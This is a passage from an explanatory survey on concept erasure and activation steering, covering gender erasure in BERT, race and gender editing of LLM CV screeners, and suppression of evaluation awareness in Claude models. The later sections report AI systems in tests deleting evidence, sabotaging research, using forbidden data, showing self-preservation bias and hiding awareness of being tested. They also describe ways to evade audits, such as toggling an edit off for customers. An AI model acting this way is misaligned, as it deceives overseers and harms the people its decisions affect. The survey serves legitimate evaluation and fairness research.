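A probe's failure to detect gender in a representation is often weak evidence that a model's decisions don't depend on gender, and vice versa. If a model doesn't use information that a probe can detect, erasing it changes no decisions. How well a probe detects information can also be a poor guide to how much the model uses it. Belrose and colleagues erased parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from one layer of BERT at a time. Linear probes detected parts of speech best in earlier layers, but erasing this information did the most damage in layer 11.

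Researchers tested whether a LLaMA language model with 7 billion parameters used information about parts of speech. Erasing that information from every layer raised the model's prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing a random part of the representation of the same size left the error at 0.69. The model evidently relied on the part-of-speech information. The same comparison would help an auditor judge whether an employer's classifier had relied on gender.

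The opposite mismatch is more dangerous. A linear probe may fail to predict gender while a neural network, or even a linear rule with a threshold, still treats women and men differently. Equal treatment is guaranteed only if the representation is completely independent of gender. Any decision based on it alone must then favour women and men at equal rates overall, though not necessarily within each profession.

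Several of these studies measured classifiers' decisions as well as using probes. They used the gap in true positive rates. For nurses, this is the difference between the shares of female and male nurses whom the classifier recognises as nurses. The table gives the root mean square of the gaps for all 28 professions. All rows use BERT's representations of the biographies, but the versions of the data and the classifiers differ, so each row is best read on its own.

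| Erasure method | Profession accuracy, before → after | Gap in true positive rates, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative nullspace projection | 80.9% → 75.2% | 0.184 → 0.095 |
| LEACE | 79.3% → 77.3% | 0.198 → 0.084 |
| LEACE, classifier refitted afterwards | 79.3% → 78.1% | 0.198 → 0.158 |
| LEOPARD, 250 dimensions | 79.5% → 70.1% | 0.156 → 0.106 |
| LEOPARD, 50 dimensions | 79.5% → 54.1% | 0.156 → 0.082 |

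Erasure narrowed the gap in every case but never closed it. Both LEACE rows use the same erased representations, from which a linear probe could not predict gender. Yet refitting the profession classifier to these representations nearly doubled the gap, from 0.084 to 0.158. The new classifier apparently learned to use the differences between women and men that LEACE left in place.

Nullspace projection left a smaller gap even though Ravfogel and colleagues had retrained their classifier. This may be because, in this experiment, they trained each round's gender probe on biographies from a single profession and so removed gender within professions, where the gap arises. They also removed far more of the representation, using 300 probes, and lost more accuracy.

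The narrower gaps under LEOPARD also need some caution, because a classifier that recognises fewer people in every profession has less room for a gap, and with 50 dimensions profession accuracy fell by 25 points. Saillenfest and Lemberger also summed, across all professions, the difference between the shares of women and men whom the classifier assigned to each. This total fell from 0.57 to 0.29. At 0.29, in a group with equal numbers of women and men, someone who saw only the predicted professions could guess gender correctly about 57% of the time, which is more often than the gender probe's 54.1% that had made the erasure look nearly complete.

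The results for race come from tweets, with dialect (African-American English or Standard American English) standing in for race. The classifier judges whether a tweet is happy or sad. LEOPARD with 15 dimensions reduced a probe's accuracy at predicting race from 88.0% to 57.2%, and the gap in true positive rates fell from 0.150 to 0.051. Sentiment accuracy fell from 75.8% to 70.2%, a much smaller loss than with the biographies. Ravfogel and colleagues found that the benefit on similar tweets depended on how strongly race and sentiment were correlated in the data. When they were unrelated, nullspace projection reduced the gap only from 0.19 to 0.16. When 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones were in African-American English, it reduced the gap from 0.45 to 0.15, but accuracy fell from 84% to 67%.

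### When erasure hides bias and when it corrects it

Erasure hides bias when it stops the auditor's probe from detecting gender or race but doesn't stop the model that makes the decisions from using them. Suppose an employer uses a neural network to choose applicants for interview, and an auditor trains a logistic regression to look for gender in the representations. If the employer applies LEACE first, the auditor's probe is certain to fail on the data used to fit LEACE, but the network may still use gender. He et al. point out that this failure is not evidence about leakage on new data, because the mathematics guarantees it in advance. The employer could also apply LEACE only to the copy of the representations it sends to the auditor, which would leave every decision unchanged.

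Researchers can hide bias this way without meaning to. Bolukbasi and colleagues wanted to reduce both direct and indirect bias, but their measure of direct bias fell to zero while most of the gender information remained. Simai and colleagues warn that too little erasure can give a false sense of protection, and that even their own method doesn't guarantee fairness.

Erasure can correct bias only if an applicant's text affects the decision solely through the erased representations. If another part of the system still uses the name on the CV, it can reintroduce gender. The auditor also has to compare decisions before and after the edit for new applicants, both overall and among people with the same qualifications, and check that the gap between groups has not narrowed merely because the predictions got worse. Nonlinear probes, trained on each profession separately and on everyone together,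 can show where the remaining gap comes from.

By the measure in the table, LEACE removed 58% of the gap in the biographies when the researchers kept the old classifier, but only 20% after they refitted it. For an employer that retrains its classifier regularly, LEACE is therefore only a partial correction, and an auditor who measured the gap before the first retraining would overstate its effect.

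## Cancelling race and gender directions in automated hiring

The erasure methods tested on biographies edited one representation per text, which a separate classifier then used. An employer can skip the classifier and ask a large language model directly whether to interview someone. Such a model forms a new representation at every layer for every word it processes, so the edit has to be made as the model runs. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tried this on models that screen CVs and judged the edit by the models' interview decisions.

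### Identical CVs with different names

The method comes from studies of human employers. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes the best-known one, in which Bertrand and Mullainathan sent out CVs identical except for the name. CVs with White-sounding names got 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names.

Karvonen and Marks took 120 real CVs from information technology workers and dropped nine very long ones for most of their tests. They gave each CV names and pronouns that signalled a Black or White, male or female candidate, such as "Tamika Williams (She/her)" or "Todd Baker (He/him)". The model answered yes or no to whether the candidate should get an interview. Because the versions of each CV have the same qualifications, any gap in interview rates comes from the name or pronoun.

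Every prompt also included one of four instructions against bias. The first was a short reminder that discrimination is illegal, and the second warned of legal trouble if the model favoured any group, including historically disadvantaged ones. The third told the model to check for hidden assumptions, and the fourth was a long statement of fair hiring principles.

In this simple test the instructions seemed to work, as earlier studies had found. The average racial gap was at most about 2 percentage points in each of the four open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download). The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the job's location, the company's name and text from the company's careers page. With Meta's details, the gap in Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 points to more than 11. Three leading commercial models of the time, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet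 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had gaps of 6 to 9 points. Across all the tests, gaps reached 12 points when averaged over the four instructions, and 15 points with a single instruction.

The gaps favoured Black and female candidates. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the language about diversity on Meta's careers page caused them, but the gaps were about as large after they deleted it. By contrast, *Linguistic Triggers* cites an audit in which a different kind of system, one that ranks CVs by their embeddings, favoured White-associated names in 85% of comparisons.

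Part of the explanation may be that the simple test was easy to pass. A model that accepts nearly everyone has little room to discriminate, and Mistral accepted 87% of the applications in the simple test but only 40% when given Meta's details. High acceptance rates can't fully explain the result, though, because GPT-4o rejected about a quarter of the applications in the simple test with a racial gap of only about 1 point.

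Asking the commercial models to explain their reasoning before answering made the gap smaller, but it grew again when the prompt said that only the top 10% of candidates should get through. The explanations did not help find the bias. Claude 4 Sonnet gave different answers for 63 CVs depending on the name, and its reasoning never mentioned race or gender. For example, it accepted Tamika Williams, citing her long experience and engineering degree, and rejected Todd Baker, who had the same CV, citing a dated format and a military background among its reasons.

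### How affine concept editing works

Karvonen and Marks needed an edit that would hold when the prompt changed. They used affine concept editing, which Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, developed to control whether a model refuses a request. For race, the hiring version works as follows at each layer:

1. Run the model on texts about Black candidates and on matching texts about White candidates, and average the activations for each group. Call the averages r₁ and r₂.
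2. Subtract one average from the other and rescale the result to length 1. This is the race direction, u.
3. Find the midpoint between the two groups along that direction, b = ½(r₁ · u + r₂ · u).
4. While the model processes a CV, move every activation v along u until its component in that direction equals b.

The last step is the formula

v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

The researchers did the same for gender and subtracted both terms, at every word and in every layer.

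Suppose an activation has only two numbers, and the group averages are (7, 11) and (1, 3). Their difference is (6, 8), which has length 10, so u is (0.6, 0.8). The averages have components of 13 and 3 along u, so b is 8. Now take one CV under two names:

| | Activation | Component along u | After the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First name | (9, 7) | 11 | (7.2, 4.6) |
| Second name | (6, 3) | 6 | (7.2, 4.6) |

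The two versions become identical, so the rest of the model must process them identically. The example is idealised because the activations for the two names differ only along u. If the second activation were (6, 4), the edit would move it to (6.72, 4.96), and the remaining difference could still affect later layers.

Adding an ordinary steering vector to both activations would shift them equally and leave them 5 apart. Setting the component to zero would make them identical, but would put them at (2.4, −1.8), far from either group's average. Marshall and colleagues argue that zero has no special meaning in activation space, and found that zeroing a direction made one model produce gibberish. Karvonen and Marks had similar trouble with Gemma-3, which stopped giving valid answers.

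Marshall and colleagues set their neutral value to the average for requests that a model answers. Neither race nor gender has a neutral group, so the hiring study used the midpoint. Using the midpoint also means the developer doesn't need to know which group the model favours.

Before setting the length of u, the researchers also divided each coordinate of the difference by its standard deviation, a step the example leaves out. This reduced the damage to Gemma-3, but it also means the edit no longer makes the two groups' averages exactly equal, so it lacks LEACE's guarantee against linear probes.

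### Results on real CVs

The race and gender directions came from a simple synthetic dataset that a language model had written for an earlier study. It contains 116 scenarios, each about a paragraph long, describing decisions such as hiring or lending. The researchers tested the edit on real CVs with company details that were not in those scenarios.

In one test, the researchers removed the names and added a line about membership of a college alumni network. Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black colleges, signalled a Black candidate, and Georgetown and Emory signalled a White one. The table gives the interview rate for Black candidates minus the rate for White candidates, in percentage points, before and after the edit. Each figure is an average over the four instructions.

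| Model | Meta, names | General Motors, top 10% only, names | Meta, colleges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 11.6 → −0.6 | 5.7 → 0.2 | 7.6 → −1.0 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 10.3 → 0.2 | 5.3 → −0.6 | 7.6 → −2.1 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 3.8 → 0.5 | 2.5 → 0.0 | 2.6 → 1.0 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 2.1 → −0.5 | 5.3 → 0.5 | 2.3 → 0.3 |

Karvonen and Marks report that the remaining bias, including gender bias, is typically under 1% and always below 2.5%. Those limits apply to averages over four instructions, in which gaps in opposite directions cancel, but an employer will use only one instruction. With one instruction, the edited Gemma-3 12B favoured women by 5.4 points, up from 3.6 before the edit, and with another it favoured men by 3.2. In the college test, one instruction left a gap of 4.5 points in favour of White candidates. Some of this is probably chance, since each figure comes from about 220 pairs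 of applications.

Even so, this is good evidence of a substantive edit. The researchers built the edit from activations but judged it by the model's decisions, which they had not trained it to improve. They also tested it on CVs, companies and a hiring standard that they had not used to build it. The college result is the most persuasive, because directions learned from explicit signals such as names also reduced bias when the clue was a candidate's college. Colleges differ in prestige as well as in the race of their students, but a direction learned from names would be unlikely to remove a preference for prestige.

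Similar edits do not always work this well. Karvonen and Marks cite an earlier attempt to erase racial information from two smaller models. That attempt removed about half of the bias and transferred poorly between prompt templates.

### Who gained and lost interviews

The researchers checked for general damage with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. Scores fell by 0.1 points for Mistral, 0.5 for Gemma-2, 1.1 for Gemma-3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B. In the simple hiring test, where there was little bias to remove, the share of candidates accepted changed by at most 1.8 points.

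With Meta's details, it changed much more:

| Model | Black candidates accepted | White candidates accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 45.5% → 32.7% | 33.9% → 33.2% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 58.6% → 67.1% | 48.3% → 66.9% |

Mistral's gap closed because Black candidates got fewer interviews, while White candidates' chances barely changed. Gemma-3 12B accepted both groups more often than it had previously accepted the favoured group. The study attributes these shifts mainly to the correction of bias, but closing a gap doesn't require raising the overall rate above both original rates. Activations midway between the two groups' evidently don't produce an interview rate midway between theirs.

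Whether these changes are improvements depends on which applicants deserved an interview. The CVs didn't include that information, and MMLU doesn't measure it. An employer would want to compare the edited model's choices with those of experienced recruiters before using it.

### Other groups and other signals

The study covers two racial groups and two genders in one line of work, and its prompts lacked detailed job descriptions. An edit built for those groups may do nothing about age, disability or other ethnicities. Applicants also reveal their identity in ways the study didn't test, such as the culturally distinctive middle names or membership of a historically Black fraternity that *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) added to CVs. The college result gives some reason to hope that the race direction would cover these signals too, but this would need to be tested.

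Bias can also affect hiring decisions through directions other than race. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) found a direction for expertise that influences hiring decisions when researchers steer along it. The models' expertise scores differed between demographic groups, although hiring rates in that experiment did not differ significantly. If a model already represents a candidate as less expert because of their race, removing the race information afterwards may be too late. Editing every layer, as Karvonen and Marks did, reduces this risk because the edits start before such a judgement can form.

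Even without any edit, a model can seem fair while its activations still differ with an applicant's apparent race. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, gave language models 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in a racially associated name. Approval rates were equal, but the average difference between the two groups' activations grew from layer to layer. By adding this difference back at a sensitive layer, the researchers could reverse nearly all of the decisions they targeted. In one model, pushing White-named applications towards the Black average had a strong effect, while the opposite push had little. Another model showed the reverse pattern.

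These pushes show that equal approval rates can depend on later layers not using information that is still there. They were up to 40 times the average difference that the names produce, so they don't show that the models discriminate in ordinary use. The researchers could also make a model consistently biased by training fewer than 6,000 added parameters in a single layer. The model would have passed an audit of its outputs just before that change. The hiring edit may be more robust because it cancels much of the difference itself, but testing this would require retraining the edited model and measuring the gap again.

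### Switching the edit off

Like a steering vector, the edit doesn't change the model's weights, so a vendor could turn it on for an audit and off for customers, perhaps to recover the points lost on MMLU.

The same code can also make the bias worse. Put a multiplier c in front of the correction:

v′ = v − c(v · u − b)u

Setting c to 1 cancels the difference between the two names, setting it to 0 changes nothing, and setting it to −1 doubles the distance between them in the example from 5 to 10. The auditor therefore has to test the system customers use, sending it paired CVs at times the vendor can't predict.

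Many employers can't edit the model they use because they rent it commercially and never see its weights. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) notes that written instructions are one of the few measures open to them. Such instructions failed once the prompts became realistic. Unless the model's developer offers to run the edit, these employers can only test different prompts on their own applications and keep checking the results.

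### Whether a direction is a concept

The edit is based on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a model encodes each high-level concept as a direction in activation space. If race is encoded this way, removing its direction should remove the model's representation of race for any prompt. Evidence against the strong form of this hypothesis is growing, mostly from work on steering vectors.

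*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) tested steering vectors on 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about a model's behaviour and personality. The vectors worked on average, but they made the desired answer less likely for about a third of the questions, ranging from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour. Steering was most reliable when the differences between positive and negative examples all pointed in a similar direction. A developer can check this before using an edit, for example by measuring whether changing the name on different CVs moves their activations in a similar direction.

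Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tested three other methods on up to 36 models. Two of them try to replace worked examples in a prompt with a vector. With the better one, only 20% of the combinations of model and task reached 90% of the accuracy that five worked examples give. An extensive search for the best settings raised that share to 52%. The method's creators had reported success on far fewer models. The hiring edit's success on four models, three of them from one family, might also fail to extend to others.

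Neither study tested affine editing, and Braun and colleagues are unsure whether their results extend to it. One reason to expect some difference is that a steering vector has to push a model towards a behaviour from any starting point, while the hiring edit only has to make the model's representations of two versions of a CV more alike.

Two other papers cast doubt on what a successful steering vector reveals. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, point out that a model's output is insensitive to many directions in its activations. Adding one of these directions to a steering vector produces almost the same behaviour, so infinitely many vectors fit the evidence equally well. They also compared vectors that two standard methods produced for the same trait. Some pairs pointed in quite different directions, but the steered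 texts scored about the same. This comparison is weaker evidence than the mathematical argument, because two vectors that hardly steered at all would pass it too. Shukla, in *Behavior Is Not Representation*, broke steering vectors for 950 concepts down into features found by another interpretability tool. The matching feature appeared no more often than expected by chance.

*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, November 2026) gives a counterexample to the idea that a direction stands for one concept. Hewitt trained a single vector that steers a language model towards a different task at each of four strengths. One of the tasks is writing text with a negative sentiment. If the direction stood for one concept, applying it more strongly should have produced more of the same. Hewitt also found two vectors that each steer towards their own task but, when added together,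 steer towards an unrelated third one.

Hewitt built these vectors to behave this way, so they don't show that a race direction computed from averages would do the same. Hewitt answers the objection that trained vectors are unnatural by arguing that they steer better than averages do and that an average of activations is an odd object too. This is a fair reply to anyone who assumes averages are special, but it doesn't establish how often vectors behave this way when nobody has designed them to. Hewitt also accepts that some directions may really be linear.

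Both of Hewitt's results are relevant to the hiring edit. The edit shifts the activations for some CVs much more than for others, and a larger shift may have effects beyond removing more race information. It also subtracts a race term and a gender term together, and their combined effect may not equal the sum of their separate effects. Either problem could have caused the jump in Gemma-3 12B's acceptance rate, though the study doesn't establish the cause.

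### Relying on measured effects

The gap still fell from 11.6 points to 0.6, and an edit can work even if the theory behind it is wrong. Hewitt advises practitioners to rely on strong evaluations and use whichever methods control models best. Venkatesh and Kurapath are more cautious and argue that behavioural tests are not enough to make such interventions reliable. But for a developer who wants equal interview rates, it doesn't matter if u also contains something unrelated to race, provided that someone has measured what else the edit changes. An auditor who steers a model to find out what it represents needs extra controls, such as random vectors of the same size.

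If race were known to be a single direction, a few successful tests would be a reason to expect the edit to work everywhere. Without that assumption, the results support the edit only for these four models, for IT jobs and for prompts like the ones the researchers used. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, found that steering vectors for writing preferences varied in effectiveness when tested on summaries and emails. An employer that starts hiring nurses, rewrites its prompts or updates its model should measure the gap again and count how many people in each group get an interview.

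## Suppressing a model's awareness of being tested

In the hiring study, researchers edited activations to change a model's decisions. Auditors use the same kind of edit to check whether a model's good behaviour depends on being tested. Many language models can recognise a safety test, and some write in their answers that they are being tested. If a model behaves well because it has recognised the test, the result doesn't reliably show how it will treat real users, even if nobody meant to mislead the auditor.

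Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, whether or not the model states it. To measure its effect, evaluators steer the model away from its internal representation of being tested and run the test again. If the model then behaves worse, it may have behaved better the first time partly because it recognized the test.

### The experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), the safety report for its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, describes 100 "honeypots", invented scenarios that give the model a chance to do something wrong apparently unobserved. In one, the model works as a company's assistant and has been giving the company's techniques to students. It learns from emails that a compliance scan may expose this, and that it could delete the evidence during a maintenance window when nobody logs its actions. The unedited model took no misaligned actions,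 such as deleting evidence, in any of the 100 scenarios, but in more than 80% of them it said that the situation looked like a test.

The researchers chose 14 vectors that might represent this awareness. Four came from subtracting the activations for one prompt from those for another, such as "The following is a real scenario" from "The following is a fictional scenario". The other ten came from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many separate features, only a few of which are active at once. The researchers had labelled these features by the text that activates them, such as "Fake or suspicious content" and "Living in a simulation or dream". Four of the ten had become more active on tests of misalignment as training went on.

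They then steered the model against each vector throughout its response. They set the steering strength by trial and error, looking for the largest effect that didn't make the text incoherent, and used a classifier to discard garbled responses.

Suppressing any of the 14 vectors made the model mention a test less often. Some also led to misaligned actions, usually in 0–5% of the honeypots and at most in 8–9%. As a control, the researchers suppressed ten autoencoder features picked at random, at the same strength as the chosen features. This reduced mentions of testing less and produced no misaligned actions.

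The effect varied between tests:

| Test | Unedited responses that mention a test | Misaligned actions, unedited | Misaligned actions, awareness suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9% |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | up to a few per cent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

The previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, took misaligned actions in about 11% of the honeypots and more than 40% of the sabotage scenarios. Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour depends partly on evaluation awareness, but that it had also improved for other reasons. The sabotage results support this well, since suppressing that awareness undid only a small part of the improvement. The honeypot results are less reassuring, because the most effective vector undid most of the 11-point improvement, although the typical vector undid much less.

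In longer tests, another model acted as an auditor, trying to draw out bad behaviour over many turns. Suppressing either of two vectors increased several kinds of concerning behaviour, clearly more than suppressing random features did. This behaviour was mostly compliance with harmful instructions, and the edited model did not start pursuing harmful aims of its own. In one scenario, the unedited model refused to train a classifier on user data marked "do not use". With the "Fake or suspicious content" feature suppressed, the model used the data and noted that this broke the rules.

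### Changes in the 2026 system cards

Anthropic repeated the experiment in its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. All the vectors, including the controls, now came from contrasting pairs of prompts. The control pairs had no bearing on safety, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it. The researchers applied every vector at the same strength, about a tenth of the typical size of the model's activations. They also added tests of flattery, deceiving users and knowledge of biology. They used the biology questions to check for sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming to seem less dangerous, and found no evidence of it.

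Suppressing the vector that contrasts an AI undergoing testing with an AI having a conversation moderately increased misaligned behaviour in the long automated audits. The increase was mainly in cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions from the company deploying the model. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose above that of the unedited Opus 4.5 but stayed below that of Sonnet 4.5. The other vectors and the controls had much less effect, and the effects on the other tests were limited.

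Anthropic gives two explanations. The model may help with misuse more readily in real life than the tests suggest. Alternatively, checking whether a request is a test may be part of how the model detects misuse, in which case it would also check with real users and the unedited result would stand. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, a commentary on the card, thezvi suggests that it shouldn't be very hard to find out which is right. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the model's sabotage risk. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but recommended investigating evaluation awareness more deeply.

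Later models recognise tests at least as well. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models did, and that its activations largely distinguish tests from real use. Anthropic had so far seen only modest effects on behaviour.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are a single model released in September with two levels of safeguards. It reports that the model was among the best the company had tested at controlling what its written reasoning contains, which Anthropic takes as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. As models get better at this, evaluators can infer less from their failure to mention a test.

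### Awareness that the model does not state

A natural language autoencoder can look for evaluation awareness in a model's activations instead of its text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built one from two modified copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation and describes it in words. The other, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training minimises the average of

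‖h − R(V(h))‖²

where h is the activation, V(h) is the verbalizer's description and R(V(h)) is the rebuilt activation. A good description therefore contains the information needed to rebuild the activation. The finished autoencoders accounted for 60–80% of the variation in the activations.

Training does not directly reward descriptions for being true or even readable. The researchers kept them readable by first training both copies on ordinary summaries of text. The descriptions still contain invented details, such as quotations that are not in the original text. Broad themes are more reliable, especially when they recur in the descriptions of neighbouring words.

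The researchers used this method on Claude Opus 4.6. In one test, the model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. In one response, the model declined to blackmail him and never mentioned a test, but a description of its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

To measure how common this was, they took 50 random points in each response and counted the response as aware if any of the descriptions referred to a test. On 10 of 16 tests, more than 5% of responses counted as aware. On 7 of those 10, the model never mentioned a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports a rate of 16% on a test of destructive actions while coding and 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a standard coding test. The rate was below 1% in real conversations.

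The comparison with real use is essential because a response counts as aware if any of its 50 descriptions refers to a test, so even rare mistakes can affect many responses. If one description in 1,000 referred to a test by accident, about 5% of responses would count as aware. On SWE-bench Verified, 26% did, which is well above that, but it doesn't mean the model was 26% sure it was being tested.

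The method can also miss awareness. On the blackmail test, it found less awareness than the model openly stated, partly because 50 points are a small sample of a long response. The descriptions often didn't mention testing even at points next to an open statement about it.

Nobody can observe directly whether the model recognises a test, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether their measure of awareness moved as expected. Steering the model towards the idea of being tested raised the measure on all six tests, and steering away lowered it. This check is partly circular, because steering itself adds information about testing to the activations that the verbalizer describes. A second check, which avoids this problem, used prompts from eleven tests that Claude had rewritten to sound more like real requests. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all eleven, though several of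 the differences were small enough to be chance.

They also re-analysed transcripts of nine alignment tests from the suppression experiment on Opus 4.6. On six of the tests, they found almost no awareness, stated or unstated, even before any steering, so suppression could hardly have changed the model's behaviour there. On the other three, both kinds of awareness fell steadily as the steering got stronger.

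They also found little awareness of being tested in real conversations that Anthropic had flagged as harmful or as attempts to get round its safeguards. This is some evidence that Opus 4.6 does not routinely recognise misuse by checking whether it is being tested, which makes the more worrying explanation of the suppression result somewhat more likely.

### A benchmark on which suppression made no difference

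*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) asked models whether a company should replace its AI system with one that scores slightly better. Each model answered 1,000 such questions twice, once as the system in use and once as the proposed replacement, with the same scores both times. The self-preservation rate is the share of questions on which the model recommended itself both times. This rate would be zero for a model that judged only by the scores and 25% for one that answered at random.

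Some models wrote that the question might be a test. If they were hiding a bias for that reason, suppressing their awareness should have raised the rate. The researchers tried this on two models, and also steered in the opposite direction to increase awareness:

| Self-preservation rate | No steering | Awareness suppressed | Awareness increased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B | 56.7% | 56.2% | 39.9% |
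| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 33.2% | 22.4% | 27.0% |

Suppression did not raise the rate in either model. Migliarini and colleagues therefore report no evidence that the models were hiding the bias during the test. This is plausible for Nemotron, because it mentioned a test in only 0.8% of its outputs to begin with. Increasing its awareness raised that share to 5.2%, so the direction was related to testing.

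The Qwen results are harder to interpret. Qwen's rate fell whichever way the researchers steered, and the unsteered rate had a standard deviation of 15 points between runs. Both steered rates are close to the 25% that random answers would give. Steering may simply have made the answers less consistent, and the study reports no results from steering in random directions, which could rule this out.

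In a separate experiment, the researchers added "This is an evaluation" to the prompt. The same Qwen model's rate fell from 33.2% to 19.7%, while the rate for a version without extended reasoning hardly changed, so sensitivity to being tested may differ between versions of one model. Claude Haiku 4.5 mentioned a test in 9.4% of its outputs and had a rate of only 12.7%. It would have been a more informative model to edit, but the researchers could not steer it.

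### Damage and side effects

Steering can damage a model's reasoning while leaving its text coherent, and the damaged model may do harm that the intact model never would. This may have happened with Sonnet 4.5 in the compliance-scan scenario, where the edited model deleted the evidence without discussing whether it should. Anthropic notes that this is unusual when the model misbehaves without steering, and suggests that the edit may have impaired its reasoning or led it to take every available action without considering the ethics. Impaired reasoning explains the user-data case less well, because there the edited model still identified the rule it was breaking.

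The edit could also remove something besides evaluation awareness. If a vector combined awareness with ethical behaviour, suppressing it would make the model behave worse even if awareness had no effect. Anthropic considers this less likely because the prompts and feature labels don't refer to good or bad conduct. But the "Fake or suspicious content" feature had some of the strongest effects in the long audits, and a model needs to recognise suspicious content in ordinary work, such as a forged invoice. Suppressing that feature may make the model easier to exploit whether or not anyone is testing it.

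Evidence from unedited responses avoids both problems. Anthropic sampled ten responses to each honeypot from an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5, which sometimes misbehaved without any steering. Among responses that didn't mention a test, four of the awareness features predicted which ones were misaligned, but only slightly better than chance. This supports a real but weak link between awareness and good behaviour. The link doesn't have to involve deception, since recognising a test might remind the model of its principles.

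### How demanding the random controls are

Random controls are the main evidence that suppression works by reducing awareness and not by disturbing the model. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *STEERCHECK*, studied how much such controls can prove. Their example was a vector intended to make Qwen3-14B less sycophantic, meaning less inclined to agree with users who are wrong. They compared it with 960 control directions of three kinds:

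- Isotropic directions point anywhere in activation space with equal probability.
- Subspace directions lie within the eight dimensions along which the model's activations vary most.
- Sign-randomized directions use the same pairs of prompts as the real vector, but a coin flip decides which prompt in each pair to subtract from the other.

Vectors of equal length can disturb a model to very different degrees. The researchers therefore adjusted the strength of each vector until it changed the model's predictions on unrelated text by about the same amount, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. After this adjustment, the real vector had an average effect of 4.23 on their score.

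| Control | Effect that 95% of controls stayed below | Controls that beat the real vector | Controls pointing in much the same direction as the real vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0% |
| Subspace | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 8% |
| Sign-randomized | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 25% |

The last column counts controls whose cosine similarity with the real vector was at least 0.5, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. The real vector easily beat the isotropic controls. It narrowly failed the researchers' strict test against the sign-randomized controls, with a p-value of 0.016 when they required less than 0.01. But all four controls that beat it had a similarity above 0.8, so they were nearly copies of it. The failure is therefore weak evidence that the vector's effect is unrelated to sycophancy. Beating the isotropic controls is also weak evidence that the effect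 is related to sycophancy, because those controls are nearly all at right angles to the real vector and have little effect on anything relevant.

The vector also failed a requirement for the prompts on which it worked worst, because it did no better there than any of the three kinds of control. An average effect can hide such prompts. The standard can be met, since vectors that switch a model's text from English to French passed all the comparisons in two models.

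Luo and colleagues' method shows where the controls in the system cards are strong and weak, although they did not test evaluation awareness. Sonnet 4.5's controls were real features of the model, which makes them more demanding than isotropic directions. Opus 4.6's controls were better still for vectors made from prompts, because the researchers made both the same way. But neither experiment adjusted the controls to disturb the model's predictions as much as the tested vectors did, and in the Sonnet 4.5 experiment the vectors made from prompts also differed in length from the controls.

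The number of controls also limits how low the p-value can be, with a minimum of 1/(n + 1) for a vector that beats all n of its controls. With Sonnet 4.5's ten controls, this is 1/11, or about 9%, for any one vector. Several vectors together provide stronger evidence, but many of them represent closely related ideas. A sign-randomized control would not have worked for a vector made from a single pair of prompts, because flipping one pair only gives the same vector or its reverse. That comparison requires vectors built from many pairs.

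### Training a model to seem less aware

A developer could also try to reduce evaluation awareness permanently through training. If the model then mentions tests less often, it may have become less sensitive to them, or it may still recognise them without saying so. The second possibility is realistic, since Opus 4.6 showed only unstated awareness on seven tests. In that case, the change would be cosmetic and would leave evaluators worse off, because they would lose an easy way to see which tests the model recognises.

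Measuring awareness inside the model doesn't fully solve the problem if training also targets that measure. Earlier work on shortcuts found that a network penalised for representing something in one direction can represent it in others. Migliarini and colleagues similarly warn against training on their benchmark, because a lower self-preservation rate could hide the misaligned behaviour without removing its cause.

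The developer wants a model that behaves the same whether or not it recognises a test. Evaluators can check this by using material not used in the training to compare the model's behaviour on obvious tests, on versions rewritten to resemble real requests, and in real use. How often the model mentions being tested matters little if it behaves equally well in all three. But if it behaves worse as the tests become more realistic, the training has not corrected the problem, even if awareness has fallen on every measure.

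## Training a model against a detector of dishonesty

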